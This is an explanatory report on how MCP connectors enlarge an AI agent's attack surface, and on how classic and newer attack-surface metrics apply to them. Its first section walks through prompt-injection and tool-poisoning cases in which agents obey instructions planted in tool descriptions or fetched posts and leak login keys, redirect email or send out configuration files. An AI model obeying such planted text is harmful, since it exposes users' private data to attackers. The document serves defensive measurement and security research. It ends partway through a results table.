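# Measuring how each new tool connector widens an AI agent's attack surface

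## What a connector adds to an agent, and who can attack through it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that searches a mailbox or runs code. Each tool has a name, a text description and input fields. The model only produces text. A separate application, the host, runs the agent, holds its connections and turns the model's text into calls. Chat clients and code editors are typical hosts. Some tools are built into the host, and the rest come from connectors, which are packages or remote services that each supply one or more tools.

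The most common kind of connector is a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, every new data source had previously needed its own custom integration, and MCP offered a single protocol instead. By July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP development kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026).

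Each connector also adds to an agent's attack surface, meaning the parts of the system that an attacker can use to send data in, get data out or cause damage. A connector's marginal attack surface is the change in a chosen measure of attack surface when a user adds that connector to a given set. Measuring this change requires knowing what the connector gives the model and who might abuse it.

### How one request runs

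An MCP server can run on the user's computer or on someone else's. The host's configuration file holds either the command that starts a local server or the web address of a remote one. The host opens a separate connection to each server. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation history stays with the host, and no server should be able to read all of it or see into another server.

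Suppose a user asks about the weather in New York, the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool calls. The request runs as follows:

1. The host asks each connected server for its tools. The server replies with a name, a description and an input format for each tool, and the host adds them to its list.
2. The host sends the model one request, which contains the host's own standing instructions (the system prompt), the tool list and the conversation so far.
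3. The model either answers in text or names a tool and fills in its inputs, here a weather tool and "New York".
4. The host passes the call to the right server, which runs the tool and returns a result.
5. The host adds the result to the conversation and sends it to the model, which may call another tool or write the final answer.

Li and Gao (2025) observed this traffic directly in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*. They connected the code editor Cursor to an OpenAI account that logged every request and response, then repeated their experiments on three other hosts. The hosts called whatever tool the model specified, with whatever inputs it provided, without verifying its output. The remaining check is the user, whom hosts ask to confirm each call by default. However, hosts also offer an automatic mode that skips confirmation, and the specification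 only recommends that a human be able to refuse a call.

Two kinds of text in this cycle come from outside. The connector's publisher writes the descriptions in step 1, and the results in step 5 can contain anything the tool fetched, including a web page or an email from a stranger. The model reads both in the same context as the user's request.

### Prompt injection and tool poisoning

In prompt injection, an attacker places text in content the agent reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. A job applicant might hide a line in a CV that orders the model screening it to approve the candidate. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop SQL injection because a database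 engine can treat part of a query as data and never execute it. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

Training and filtering can make injection harder, but David C argued that there may never be a complete fix. He advised designers to plan for the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. On that view, the harm from a successful injection depends heavily on which connectors the user has installed.

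In tool poisoning, a tool's publisher exploits the same weakness by putting malicious instructions in the tool's description. The security company Invariant Labs described the attack in April 2025 in *MCP Security Notification*. In its first experiment, the company gave Cursor a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also instructed the model to read the user's configuration file and private login key and to pass their contents in a spare input field called "sidenote". The model did so. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog hid the field's contents.

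A second experiment paired a malicious server with a trusted one that sent email. The malicious server again offered only an adding tool, whose description claimed that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. When the user asked the agent to send a message to someone else, the agent used the trusted tool to send it to the attacker. The attack did not require the agent to call the adding tool.

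That is possible because the host loads every description before the agent calls anything. For *Jumping the line*, the security firm Trail of Bits wrote a description claiming that every command on the user's machine needed a special prefix. The prefix let anyone on the machine read and change the user's home folder. The hosts and models the firm tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction when they used other tools. Asking for consent at each call therefore comes too late to stop a poisoned description from entering the context. The separation between servers does not help much either, because the model carries the instruction from one to the other.

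Neither company reported how often its attack succeeded, so these experiments establish that the route exists and leave its frequency open.

A connector's description can also change after the user has approved it. Microsoft (2026) described an illustrative scenario in which a finance team adds an outside connector that checks suppliers' bank details. The connector's developer later adds a paragraph to the description instructing the agent to attach a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to each check. If the host does not ask for fresh approval, the new text takes effect at once, and the analyst sees only a normal answer. Microsoft named no victim, but wrote that such techniques were in use against business agents in 2026. It advised companies to review a changed description as strictly as a changed system prompt.

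### Four attackers

Four kinds of attacker can make use of a connector, and they need control of quite different things.

An outsider who writes content the agent will read needs the least access. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who cannot tamper with the host, the model or any server, and who knows nothing about the victim's files. In its example, the victim's agent has tools for searching social media, reading local files and sending email. The attacker publishes a post about a security conference, with a line asking any AI assistant to read a certain configuration file and email it to a given address "for a security audit". When the victim asks for recent posts about the conference, the agent fetches the post, reads the file, which holds access keys, and emails it to that address. If the host runs tool calls automatically, the victim sees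 only the search results.

Every tool in that example works as its publisher intended, so inspecting the three connectors separately would turn up no malicious code. Zhao and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public servers and classed 1,062 of the tools (8.7%) and 370 of the servers (27.2%) as exploitable in attacks of this kind. Those figures don't measure how often a model would follow the planted text.

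A malicious publisher controls the connector's code as well as its descriptions, so it may not need to deceive the model. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts what such a publisher can do into twelve categories, based on the component that carries the attack. Some attacks take effect during installation. Users often copy a launch command from the publisher's page, and that command can give the connector access to the entire disk. Many hosts then run the connector again every time they start. *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that servers posing as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges launched data-stealing malware on Windows before the agent's first tool call.

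This attacker can also benefit from waiting. In September 2025, the security company Koi found that someone had copied the email service Postmark's connector and published the copy under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The first fifteen versions worked properly, so a review at first release would have found nothing wrong. The next version added a single line that sent a blind copy of every email to the publisher's server. Users were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week. Koi estimated that it leaked 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on guesses about how many copies were in use and how many emails each one sent.

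Other attackers take over an honest publisher's connector. Li and Gao collected 67,057 server listings from six registries and found several ways to do this. One registry could leak server owners' access tokens. Other listings pointed to deleted or renamed accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub, so an attacker could register the old name and publish a substitute. This affected 304 servers, under 0.5% of the collection, but their users would have had no reason to suspect an update. Remote connectors have a similar problem with web addresses. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reported that the security company OX had found expired domains among 15,465 public servers, and whoever registers an expired domain receives its traffic.

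An attacker can also take over code that the connector depends on. In June 2026 an attacker seized one maintainer's npm account and, according to Microsoft's threat intelligence team (2026), used it to poison more than 140 packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building agents. Users also get connectors from the npm registry. The usual defence is pinning, which means fixing a connector at a known version, but it may protect less than users expect. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes tests by the security company Corelight in which pinned servers silently fetched new dependencies.

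Finally, an attacker can exploit a coding flaw in a connector whose publisher is honest and still in control. The German web host Mittwald offered an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their hosting accounts. David (2026) recounts in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* that an attacker found a flaw in the server, read the session tokens of customers who had used it and compromised 56 customer projects. A session token keeps a user logged in, so whoever holds it does not need the password. The attacker did not have to trick a model. For this kind of attack, a connector is one more exposed program, so the metrics that researchers developed for operating systems and servers apply with little change.

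Browser plugins and extensions are the natural precedent for connectors. A plugin, such as Flash or Java, was native code that the browser loaded to handle a type of content. An extension is a third-party add-on that changes the browser's behaviour through programming interfaces the browser provides. Both put outside code in a program that handles passwords and private pages, and browser makers have spent years trying to contain the risk with permissions, isolation and store review. Unlike a browser, however, an agent can take instructions from an add-on's description.

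### Three meanings of "wider"

In one sense, a connector widens an agent's attack surface by adding exposed parts: tools, input fields, descriptions, network addresses, and stored credentials. Anyone with the connector's code and configuration can count these parts, and they matter most to an attacker looking for a coding flaw.

It can also mean that the connector adds dangerous flows, which are sequences of tool calls that carry attacker-written text to a harmful action or private data to an outsider. The programmer Simon Willison warned that MCP tools easily create a toxic combination of private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. The protocol's maintainers took up this point in March 2026, arguing that the risk of a tool that searches email depends on which other tools are in the session (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

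A wider attack surface can also mean that an attack is more likely to succeed. That likelihood depends on much more than the connector. In tests of malicious servers across several hosts and models, Zhao and colleagues found that success depended jointly on the host's design, the model's safety training and the user's awareness.

The number of tools, the number of flows an attacker can use, and the probability of a successful attack can grow at different rates. Suppose an agent has one tool that reads private files and another that sends email. Adding a web search tool brings the number of tools to three and creates the first flow from web text through the files to an outsider. Adding a unit converter brings the number of tools to four but adds no such flow. Adding a tool that posts to a public forum brings the totals to five tools and two flows, because the files can now be sent out by email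 or by forum post. The flow count also depends on who the attacker is. If the converter's publisher is malicious, the converter adds a new starting point for attacks through the other tools, because its description is part of the model's input. The probability of a successful attack might hardly change as tools are added if the model reliably ignores planted instructions, and it might jump without any new connector if the user turns off confirmation.

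## How attack surface was measured in ordinary software

The practice of scoring a program by its exposed parts began at Microsoft in the early 2000s. Michael Howard, a security manager there, wanted to know how much safer the next version of Windows would be than the one on sale. He counted the features open to attack rather than the known flaws, because a program also contains flaws that nobody has found yet. He reasoned that attackers cannot use a feature that is not running, even if flaws are later found in it.

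### Howard's score for Windows

In *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, Howard (2003) reviewed past Windows vulnerabilities and listed 17 "attack vectors", the kinds of feature through which attackers usually got in. They include open sockets (points where a program listens for network traffic), services (programs that run in the background), user accounts, web pages that run code, and files that anyone may change. Each vector has a weight, from 0.1 for a low threat to 1.0 for a severe one. Howard's Relative Attack Surface Quotient (RASQ) adds up the weights of every instance of these vectors on a running machine.

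Later that year, *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, added three vectors for scripting features in the browser and mail program, bringing the total to 20, and listed all the weights. An open socket counts 1.0. A service counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and another 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. A default service with administrator rights and one open socket therefore adds 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 for a service that is off by default, has ordinary rights and opens no socket.

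Howard scored two versions of Windows with and without Microsoft's web server, Internet Information Services (IIS), so his figures show how much adding the server changed each version's score. On Windows NT 4.0, the web server came in an add-on called the Option Pack.

| Version of Windows | Without IIS | With IIS | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | 316.9 | 597.9 | 281.0 |
| Windows Server 2003 | 173.9 | 188.8 | 14.9 |

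These totals use the original 17 vectors. Howard and colleagues calculated a score of 598.3 for NT 4.0 with IIS using all 20 vectors, so the extra three made little difference.

Adding the web server raised the score by 89% on the older system and by 9% on the newer one. Howard credited the smaller increase to the team that had redesigned IIS. Because the score is a sum, each increase depends only on the features that the web server package switched on, so the table compares two packages and doesn't show that the same package was riskier on one system than on the other. The score also didn't reflect part of the improvement. Add-in filters for IIS always ran with full system rights up to version 5.0 and ran under a restricted account by default in version 6.0, but each filter counted 1.0 in both cases.

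Howard and colleagues compared the scores with what had happened to Windows users. The worms Code Red and Nimda were a far greater risk to NT 4.0 machines with IIS than to those without it. Windows 2000 shipped with IIS switched on, and many of the users the worms hit did not know they were running it. Following Microsoft's security checklist cut the score of NT 4.0 with IIS from 598.3 to 395.4, and Code Red did not affect machines configured that way. These results are weak support for the scores because Howard had drawn his attack vectors from past attacks on Windows.

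The three authors also warned against relying heavily on the total score. A system with many open sockets and no weak accounts can get the same score as one with many weak accounts and no open sockets, though the two are vulnerable to quite different attacks. They advised comparing systems one vector at a time, and never comparing Windows with Linux. Howard added that a software maker could lower the score artificially by routing several functions through one counted point.

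### Manadhata and Wing's formal version

Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing tried Howard's method on four versions of Linux and found that it depended on Howard's expertise. They had no systematic way to choose the vectors or weights for another system, and ended up with 14 vectors, all weighted equally (Manadhata and Wing, 2011, *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*). They then replaced the expert's list with definitions that apply to any program.

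Their model treats a program as a collection of methods, which are the functions in its code. Around it is an environment made up of a user (the attacker), a shared store of data and all the other programs. An attacker can use the following resources:

- A direct entry point is a method that receives data from the environment, such as one that reads a configuration file.
- An indirect entry point is a method that receives such data from another method. When a web server passes a user's login details on to its authentication code, the method that checks them is an indirect entry point.
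- A direct exit point is a method that sends data to the environment, for instance by writing to a log file. An indirect exit point sends data out through another method.
- A channel is a means of connecting to the program, such as a network socket.
- An untrusted data item is a lasting piece of data, such as a file or a cookie, that a direct entry point reads or a direct exit point writes.

Some of these resources are much more useful to an attacker than others, so each one gets a weight, the damage potential-effort ratio. Damage potential is the harm an attacker can do by using the resource. Effort is the work the attacker must do to gain the access rights that the resource requires. For a method, damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, since an attacker who takes over a method gains its privilege. For a channel it depends on the protocol, and for a data item on the type.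 The measure of a system *s* is then three separate sums:

**Measure of *s* = ⟨ Σ der(*m*) over all *m* in *M*, Σ der(*c*) over all *c* in *C*, Σ der(*d*) over all *d* in *I* ⟩**

- *M* is the set of entry points and exit points of *s*, and *m* is one of them.
- *C* is the set of channels, and *c* is one channel.
- *I* is the set of untrusted data items, and *d* is one item.
- der is the damage potential-effort ratio of a resource.
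- Σ means that the ratios are added up over the whole set.

Keeping three separate numbers avoids adding sockets to files, which was one of the objections to Howard's total. When the numbers lead to different conclusions, the user has to decide which one matters most.

Manadhata and Wing also proved that adding resources to a program, with everything else equal, enlarges the set of potential attacks on it. They define a potential attack as any sequence of actions that includes sending data into the program or getting data out of it, so most potential attacks are harmless. The theorem does not establish how much the set grows.

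### Four servers compared

*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) applied the formula to two open-source IMAP servers, which give users access to their email, and two open-source FTP servers, which transfer files.

| Server | Methods | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier (IMAP) | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus (IMAP) | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |
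| ProFTPD (FTP) | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD (FTP) | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |

The score for each entry or exit point in Wu-FTPD is its privilege value divided by its effort value. Running as root, the highest privilege on a Unix system, has a privilege value of 5, and running as an ordinary logged-in user has a value of 3. The effort value is 3 if a login is required and 1 if not. The 39 entry and exit points that run as root and require no login contribute 39 × 5/1 = 195 points, about half the total. The 11 that run as root but require a login add only 11 × 5/3 = 18.33.

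By this measure, Cyrus is safer than Courier on methods and data but less safe on channels. Manadhata and colleagues would choose Cyrus if the main worry were an attacker gaining higher privileges on the machine. ProFTPD does better than Wu-FTPD on methods and slightly worse on data. The published method totals for Courier and ProFTPD do not match the counts and weights published with them, which give about 474 for Courier and 322 for ProFTPD. The ranking within each pair stays the same.

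All the totals are also too low. Manadhata and colleagues had no software that could trace data from one method to the next, so they could not find indirect entry and exit points automatically. For the FTP servers, they identified no indirect entry points. They found channels and data items by watching each server run in its default setup, and this method can miss any that the server opens only in special circumstances.

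The weights are a matter of judgement, so the team tested how much the rankings depended on them. They fixed the lowest privilege at 3 and the lowest access level at 1, then varied the gap between successive levels from 1 to 20. Courier has so many more entry and exit points than Cyrus that it scored higher under almost every setting. The FTP servers have similar numbers of points, so their ranking depended on the weights. Wu-FTPD scored higher (444.6 to 349.7) with a privilege gap of 2 and an access gap of 17, but ProFTPD scored higher (1,785.3 to 1,672.1) with a privilege gap of 17 and an access gap of 6.

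Manadhata and colleagues recommended that users choose a medium privilege gap, from 3 to 14, and a medium or high access gap, so that both attributes affect the outcome. Their own FTP comparison used a privilege gap of 1, which is below that range. Within the range, either FTP server can have the larger measured attack surface, depending on the access gap. The recommendation does not base the weights on observed harm.

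### Whether the scores predict vulnerabilities

Manadhata and colleagues meant the measure to be relative, for comparing versions of one program or different programs that do the same job. They claim that a larger attack surface lets attackers exploit whatever flaws exist with less effort and do more damage. The measure does not assess code quality, so a program with a small attack surface may still contain many flaws.

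A survey of twenty experienced Linux administrators, fifteen of whom worked at universities, tested the assumptions behind the method. 95% of respondents agreed that methods and channels belong in the measure, and 85% agreed that data does. 70% agreed that the damage potential-effort ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource, while 20% disagreed. Only 45% thought that a channel's protocol indicates the damage it allows, and 45% thought the same of a data item's type. Neither of these last two results was statistically significant.

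The team also went through 110 Microsoft security bulletins from January 2004 to February 2006. Many bulletins covered several flaws or several versions of Windows, so they yielded 202 observations. All 202 involved a method, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. Flaws in methods with higher privilege tended to have higher severity ratings, and flaws that required greater access rights tended to have lower ones. However, Microsoft bases its ratings on the impact of a flaw and the difficulty of exploiting it, which are close to damage potential and effort. The results therefore support the choice of attributes, but Manadhata and colleagues did not test whether a program with a higher total suffers more attacks, leaving that to future work.

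Manadhata and Wing later found that most security patches to open-source programs such as Firefox and ProFTPD lowered the programs' measured attack surface. They also cited the Sasser worm, which did not affect Windows Server 2003. Microsoft had let only local administrators use the interface that the worm relied on, as part of its work to reduce the attack surface.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Network Attack Surface*, ran a broader test on 34 programs written in C or C++. They reduced each program's attack surface measure to a single number, multiplied it by the days since release, and compared the result with the number of vulnerabilities listed in the US National Vulnerability Database. They reported a positive correlation for 25 of the 34. The trend was similar across 53 versions of the encryption library OpenSSL, a comparison that removes most differences in popularity and type of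 user.

These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Older programs have had more time to accumulate reported vulnerabilities, so multiplying by days since release could produce some of the correlation by itself. Zhang and colleagues also chose only programs that already had listed vulnerabilities, and they afterwards attributed the exceptions to how attractive each program was to attackers. FreeType, a font library that many video games use, had more vulnerabilities than expected from its score. The backup system Amanda had only one, despite a fairly large score.

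Heumann, Keller and Türpe had warned of this difficulty in *Quantifying the Attack Surface of a Web Application*. They argued that code quality, security mechanisms and users' behaviour all affect security independently, so the expected correlation may not appear when researchers cannot control for these factors.

Attack surface may be more reliable as a guide to where a program's flaws are. Zhang and colleagues cite a Microsoft research team that approximated the attack surface of Windows 8 from crash reports, which record the code that was running when a program failed. The approximated surface covered 48.6% of the software and contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities.

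### What a sum assumes

With an additive measure, the marginal attack surface of a new component is simple to calculate:

**measure(*X* with *a*) − measure(*X*) = the sum of the weights of the resources that *a* adds**

Here *X* is everything already installed and *a* is the new component. *X* does not appear on the right-hand side, so the component adds the same amount whatever is already installed.

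Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing, in *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, built the calculation into a programming environment at the software company SAP so that developers could see what a planned feature would add. They scored the methods of three successive versions of one service at 4,649.00, 4,687.00 and 5,298.44. In the last version, SAP had closed one public interface to outside callers, which alone would have lowered the score, but new features raised it by more. The number of publicly reachable entry and exit points rose by four each time, while the score rose by 38 points and then by 611. SAP weighted methods partly by how many inputs they took and where those inputs came from.

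A summed score cannot show when one resource makes another more dangerous. Howard and colleagues saw this in their own score, which counts a socket as 1.0 whether the service behind it runs as an administrator or as an ordinary user. Some of the surveyed administrators made the same point when they rejected protocol and data type as signs of damage potential. They thought the harm possible through a channel or file depends on the methods that process the input.

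Manadhata and Wing's theory accounts for connections between methods. In their model, a method's damage potential determines how many other methods can follow it in an attack, and its effort determines how many can come before it. A method's importance therefore depends on what else the program contains. Their formula leaves this out, because the analyst assigns each level of privilege and access a fixed number in advance.

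A sum can also hide a single severe weakness. Manadhata and Wing compare a system that has 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, with a system that has one entry point with a ratio of 999. The first gets the higher score, although it is intuitively safer. They did not expect such extremes in practice, because similar programs have similar ranges of ratios. That argument is weaker for components that do very different jobs. The formula also treats every method as certain to have an exploitable flaw, since nobody can estimate the real probabilities well.

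Heumann and colleagues combined scores differently. They described a web application by 22 numbers, covering features such as forms, cookies and file uploads, and took the square root of the sum of their squares. Under this rule, a new feature's contribution depends on the existing total and always shrinks as that total grows. Allowing file uploads, which count 8, raises a site with no other exposed features from 0 to 8, but raises a site that scores 20 only to 21.5. The increase is smaller even if the new feature is exactly what an attacker needed to exploit the others.

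### Attack graphs

Zhang and colleagues stopped using addition when they extended the measure from single programs to whole networks. In their example, a fictitious campus network, an attacker on the internet can reach the administrator's computer only by breaking into other machines first. Each extra machine the attacker must break into makes the attack harder, but a sum would count it as more attack surface. Adding makes sense only for alternatives, such as computers in a classroom that each offer another way in.

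Their method starts by turning each program's attack surface into a probability. They sort the program's methods into groups by privilege and access rights, and give each group a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry standard. The probability *p* that the program has at least one exploitable unknown flaw is then:

**p = 1 − Π (1 − p₀ · bᵢ / 10)^(sᵢ / n)**

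Π multiplies the terms for all the groups together. For group *i*, *bᵢ* is the severity score and *sᵢ* is the number of methods. The formula assumes one unknown flaw for every *n* methods, and a chance *p₀* that attackers discover it. Nobody knows the values of *n* and *p₀*, so the result is useful only for comparison. With *n* = 30 and *p₀* = 0.08, Courier gets 0.384 and Cyrus 0.273, so Courier ranks higher, as it does on total for methods in the original measure.

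The next step is to draw an attack graph, which links each possible break-in to the conditions it requires and the conditions it creates. Control of the mail server, for example, creates a connection to the administrator's computer, and the next break-in requires that connection. There are two ways to combine the probabilities:

- For the worst case, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path to the target and takes the highest product. One path in the example runs through a firewall (0.48), the Courier mail server (0.384) and a program on the administrator's computer (0.04), which gives 0.0074.
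- For the average case, the analyst uses a Bayesian network, a method of calculating probabilities through linked conditions, which takes all the paths into account. The result in the example is 0.016.

How much a new program adds to the attack surface now depends on where it sits in the graph. A program on no path to the target adds nothing, which is why Zhang and colleagues could leave the 25 classroom computers out of their calculation. A program that completes the first path raises the measure from zero. Under a worst-case measure, a program also adds nothing if it only opens a path less promising to an attacker than the best existing one.

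This approach requires more information than a sum does. The analyst has to choose a target, and a different target gives a different score. The analyst also needs the network's connections, its firewall rules, and each program's source code. The work may be manageable, since in simulations on artificial networks the best shortcuts came within 5% of the full answer after measuring only a fifth of the programs.

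Zhang and colleagues left out phishing, social engineering and infected browsers, the attacks most like prompt injection. They noted that the graph could still represent the result of such an attack by treating the affected machine as one that outsiders can reach directly.

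## Scoring one connector on its own

A connector has a rough equivalent for each of the three kinds of resource in Manadhata and Wing's measure.

| Classic resource | Equivalent in a connector | What sets the damage | What sets the attacker's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Tool | What the tool can read, change or send | Whether the user must confirm the call |
| Channel | Local process or web connection, with its credential | What the credential permits | Whether the connection requires a login |
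| Untrusted data item | Email, document or web page that outsiders can edit | Which tools bring the text to the model | Who is able to write there |

A tool that reads mail is an entry point because it brings in text that an outsider could have written, and a tool that sends mail is an exit point. A web search tool is both, because the query leaves the system and the results come back in.

The damage potential-effort ratio applies less well to agents. A login requirement lowered a method's score on a mail server, but an agent has already logged in on the user's behalf. If the model follows text planted by an outsider, the outsider can act with the user's rights without logging in, so the attack takes little effort unless the host asks for confirmation.

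The effort an attacker needs to use a channel still matters. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 live remote servers. About 30% used OAuth, a standard that gives a program limited access to an account without the password, and 29% used a fixed token or key. Many of the others exposed their tools with no authentication. One of these let anyone who could connect query more than 5,000 internal customer records.

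An inbox is among the least trustworthy data sources because anyone can send email to it. Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* advises users not to have the agent process email from unverified senders, which would rule out a large part of most people's mail.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) divides the attack surface differently, into the tool interface, the transport, the server and a "composition" surface that appears only when several tools or servers interact. An analyst can score the first three for one connector alone.

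### What has no classic counterpart

Tool poisoning has no equivalent in ordinary software, where a method's documentation doesn't affect what the program does. Each tool description gives the publisher a way to attack the agent, even if the tool itself is harmless. Descriptions are easy to count, but the damage one can do depends on its wording and on the other tools the model can call.

Openly malicious descriptions seem to be rare in the official registry. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, searched the code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions like those in published demonstrations and found none. But the search used pattern matching, which misses disguised instructions, and the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories.

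The other novelty is that a publisher can change a remote connector without changing the user's installation. Manadhata and Wing scored a fixed body of code and gave each new version a new score. The registry would not show a change to a connector's tools, because none of the 72,606 version records that Kraishan collected contained tool definitions.

Even the details that the registry does record change often. Among 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed a description or destination without changing their identifiers, and 370 had moved their web address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of those moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the host application can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

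Other counts differ because they use different samples and periods. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a study by Bharti in which descriptions changed for only 8.6% of 19,099 servers over 89 days. Kraishan's figures cover eleven months, and the 3,242 servers with a changed description are 15% of the whole registry. Tools may change more than registry entries do. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the latest versions of the servers it followed had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. Any score for a connector therefore needs to include the date it was measured, since the connector may change afterwards.

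### Counting the tools a model can see

Three proposals from 2026 turn parts of this mapping into numbers. The simplest comes from Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*. They treat every tool visible to the model as authority that an attacker could borrow, and they sort tools into three levels of risk:

- Low-risk tools only read, search or summarize.
- Medium-risk tools make changes that the user can reverse, such as creating a draft or moving a file.
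- High-risk tools do something irreversible, visible to outsiders or involving a transfer of value, such as sending an email, deleting a file or paying someone.

For a set *V* of visible tools, they define two measures:

**AS(*V*) = the number of tools in *V* with medium or high risk**

**WAS(*V*) = Σ risk(*t*) over all tools *t* in *V***

AS stands for attack surface and WAS for weighted attack surface. The risk value is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk tool and 4 for a high-risk tool. Iyer and Suresh Babu describe 4 as the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step outweigh two medium-risk ones, although 3 would be enough.

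They used these measures to test a method that hides each risky tool from the agent unless the task requires it and a trusted step has authorized it, for instance by confirming the recipient of an email. The test used 182 tasks and a registry of 100 simulated tools for calendars, email and files. For 80 of the tasks, they also planted instructions in the emails or files that the agent read, in three different wordings.

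| Tools the agent sees | AS per step | WAS per step | Planted instructions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 95.00 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 7.77 | 100% |
| Tools usable at that point | 1.51 | 4.74 | 75% |
| Next tool the task needs | 0.20 | 0.45 | 25% |
| Next tool the task needs, if authorized | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0% |

Keyword filtering (second row) cut the number of risky tools by 90% but stopped none of the attacks, because an attack needs only one suitable tool and the filter left that tool visible. Both measures rank the five methods in the same order, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer the weighted version.

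The "agent" in the table was a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction if it could see the required tool. This is a deliberate worst case, so the last column measures only whether the tool was visible, not how well models resist planted instructions. Iyer and Suresh Babu then repeated the last two rows with seven real language models. All seven made the planted call in exactly 25% of trials without the authorization check and in none with it. The researchers had written a dangerous shortcut into 20 of the 80 tasks, which is also 25%, so the result reflects the design of the test more than the models.

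The protection also depends on where authorization comes from. When planted text could forge the authorization, the success rate returned to 25%. A lower score does not always mean a better system. With a weaker penalty on risk, the method reached a WAS of 0.23, the lowest in the study, but failed half of the tasks that needed an authorized action. Iyer and Suresh Babu have not yet tested the method on a benchmark that someone else designed.

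### Scoring weaknesses in the code

A tool list reveals nothing about the quality of the code behind it. For ordinary applications, Rajbhandari, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems*, had combined the damage potential-effort ratio with public records of software flaws. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, score MCP servers entirely by the weaknesses that code analysis finds in them. They take their ratings from two catalogues kept by the nonprofit MITRE, one of software weaknesses and one of attack patterns. The risk of a weakness *w* is:

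**R(*w*) = (LA × LE × MI) × (TS × CC)**

- LA is the likelihood of the matching attack, and LE is the likelihood that an attacker can exploit the weakness.
- MI is the number of stages of development at which the weakness can enter a program.
- TS is the typical severity of the attack.
- CC is the number of kinds of harm that can follow.

The score of a whole server then combines the severity of its findings with their number:

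**R(server) = R_rms × log₁₀(*N* + 1)**

R_rms is the root mean square of the findings' risk values, an average that gives extra weight to high values, and *N* is the number of findings. The logarithm keeps a very large number of findings from dominating the score.

Kumar and colleagues applied this to 222 Python servers with more than 100 stars on GitHub. They found at least one weakness in 191 of them (86.0%) and recorded 15,962 findings in total. Missing authorization checks made up 30.4% of the findings. Of the 191 servers, 47.6% fell into the "High" risk band and 18.3% into "Very High". These bands are relative, because the final step rescales each score between the lowest and highest in the sample. A different sample could therefore move a server to another band without any change to its code.

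The formula can also lower a server's score when the server gains a flaw, which a measure of attack surface should not do and the classic sum never does. A server with nine findings, each with the maximum risk of 100, scores 100 × log₁₀(10) = 100 before rescaling. If the analysis turns up a tenth finding with a risk of 5, the average falls by more than the logarithm rises, and the score drops to 98.8.

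Analysers also raise false alarms. Kraishan checked 294 findings from a different scanner by hand and judged 56% of them to be real. For command injection, where an attacker's text runs as a system command, the share was only 17%. Kraishan's scanner flagged 15.2% of servers, compared with 86% in Kumar and colleagues' study. The two studies used different detection methods and samples, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many connectors are unsafe.

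For agents, the largest omission is prompt injection, whose effects on the model Kumar and colleagues excluded from their analysis. The nearest weakness in the catalogue is the "confused deputy", a program that outsiders trick into misusing its authority. Its risk value is only 5.0, compared with 83.3 for SQL injection. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the true risk of a confused deputy depends on what the server can reach, which the catalogue ratings don't reflect.

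### Separating exposure from controls

A connector that sends email only to approved addresses is safer than one that sends it anywhere, though both have one sending tool. Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, try to capture that difference. They draw up a bill of materials for each server, modelled on the component lists that companies use to track software dependencies. It records each tool's description and input fields, whether the tool supplies sensitive data or sends data out, and what checks apply to it. They then calculate:

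**Residual risk = exposure × (1 − control coverage)**

Exposure is a weighted sum of the sensitive features. Control coverage is the share of that exposure, from 0 to 1, covered by controls such as lists of approved recipients, input checks and audit logs.

Hao and Tan built three servers with common mistakes, then hardened each one. They compared the scores and, in separate tests, the share of attacks that succeeded.

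| Workflow | Exposure | Control coverage | Residual risk | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 14 → 14 | 0.250 → 0.700 | 10.50 → 4.20 | 33.3% → 0% |
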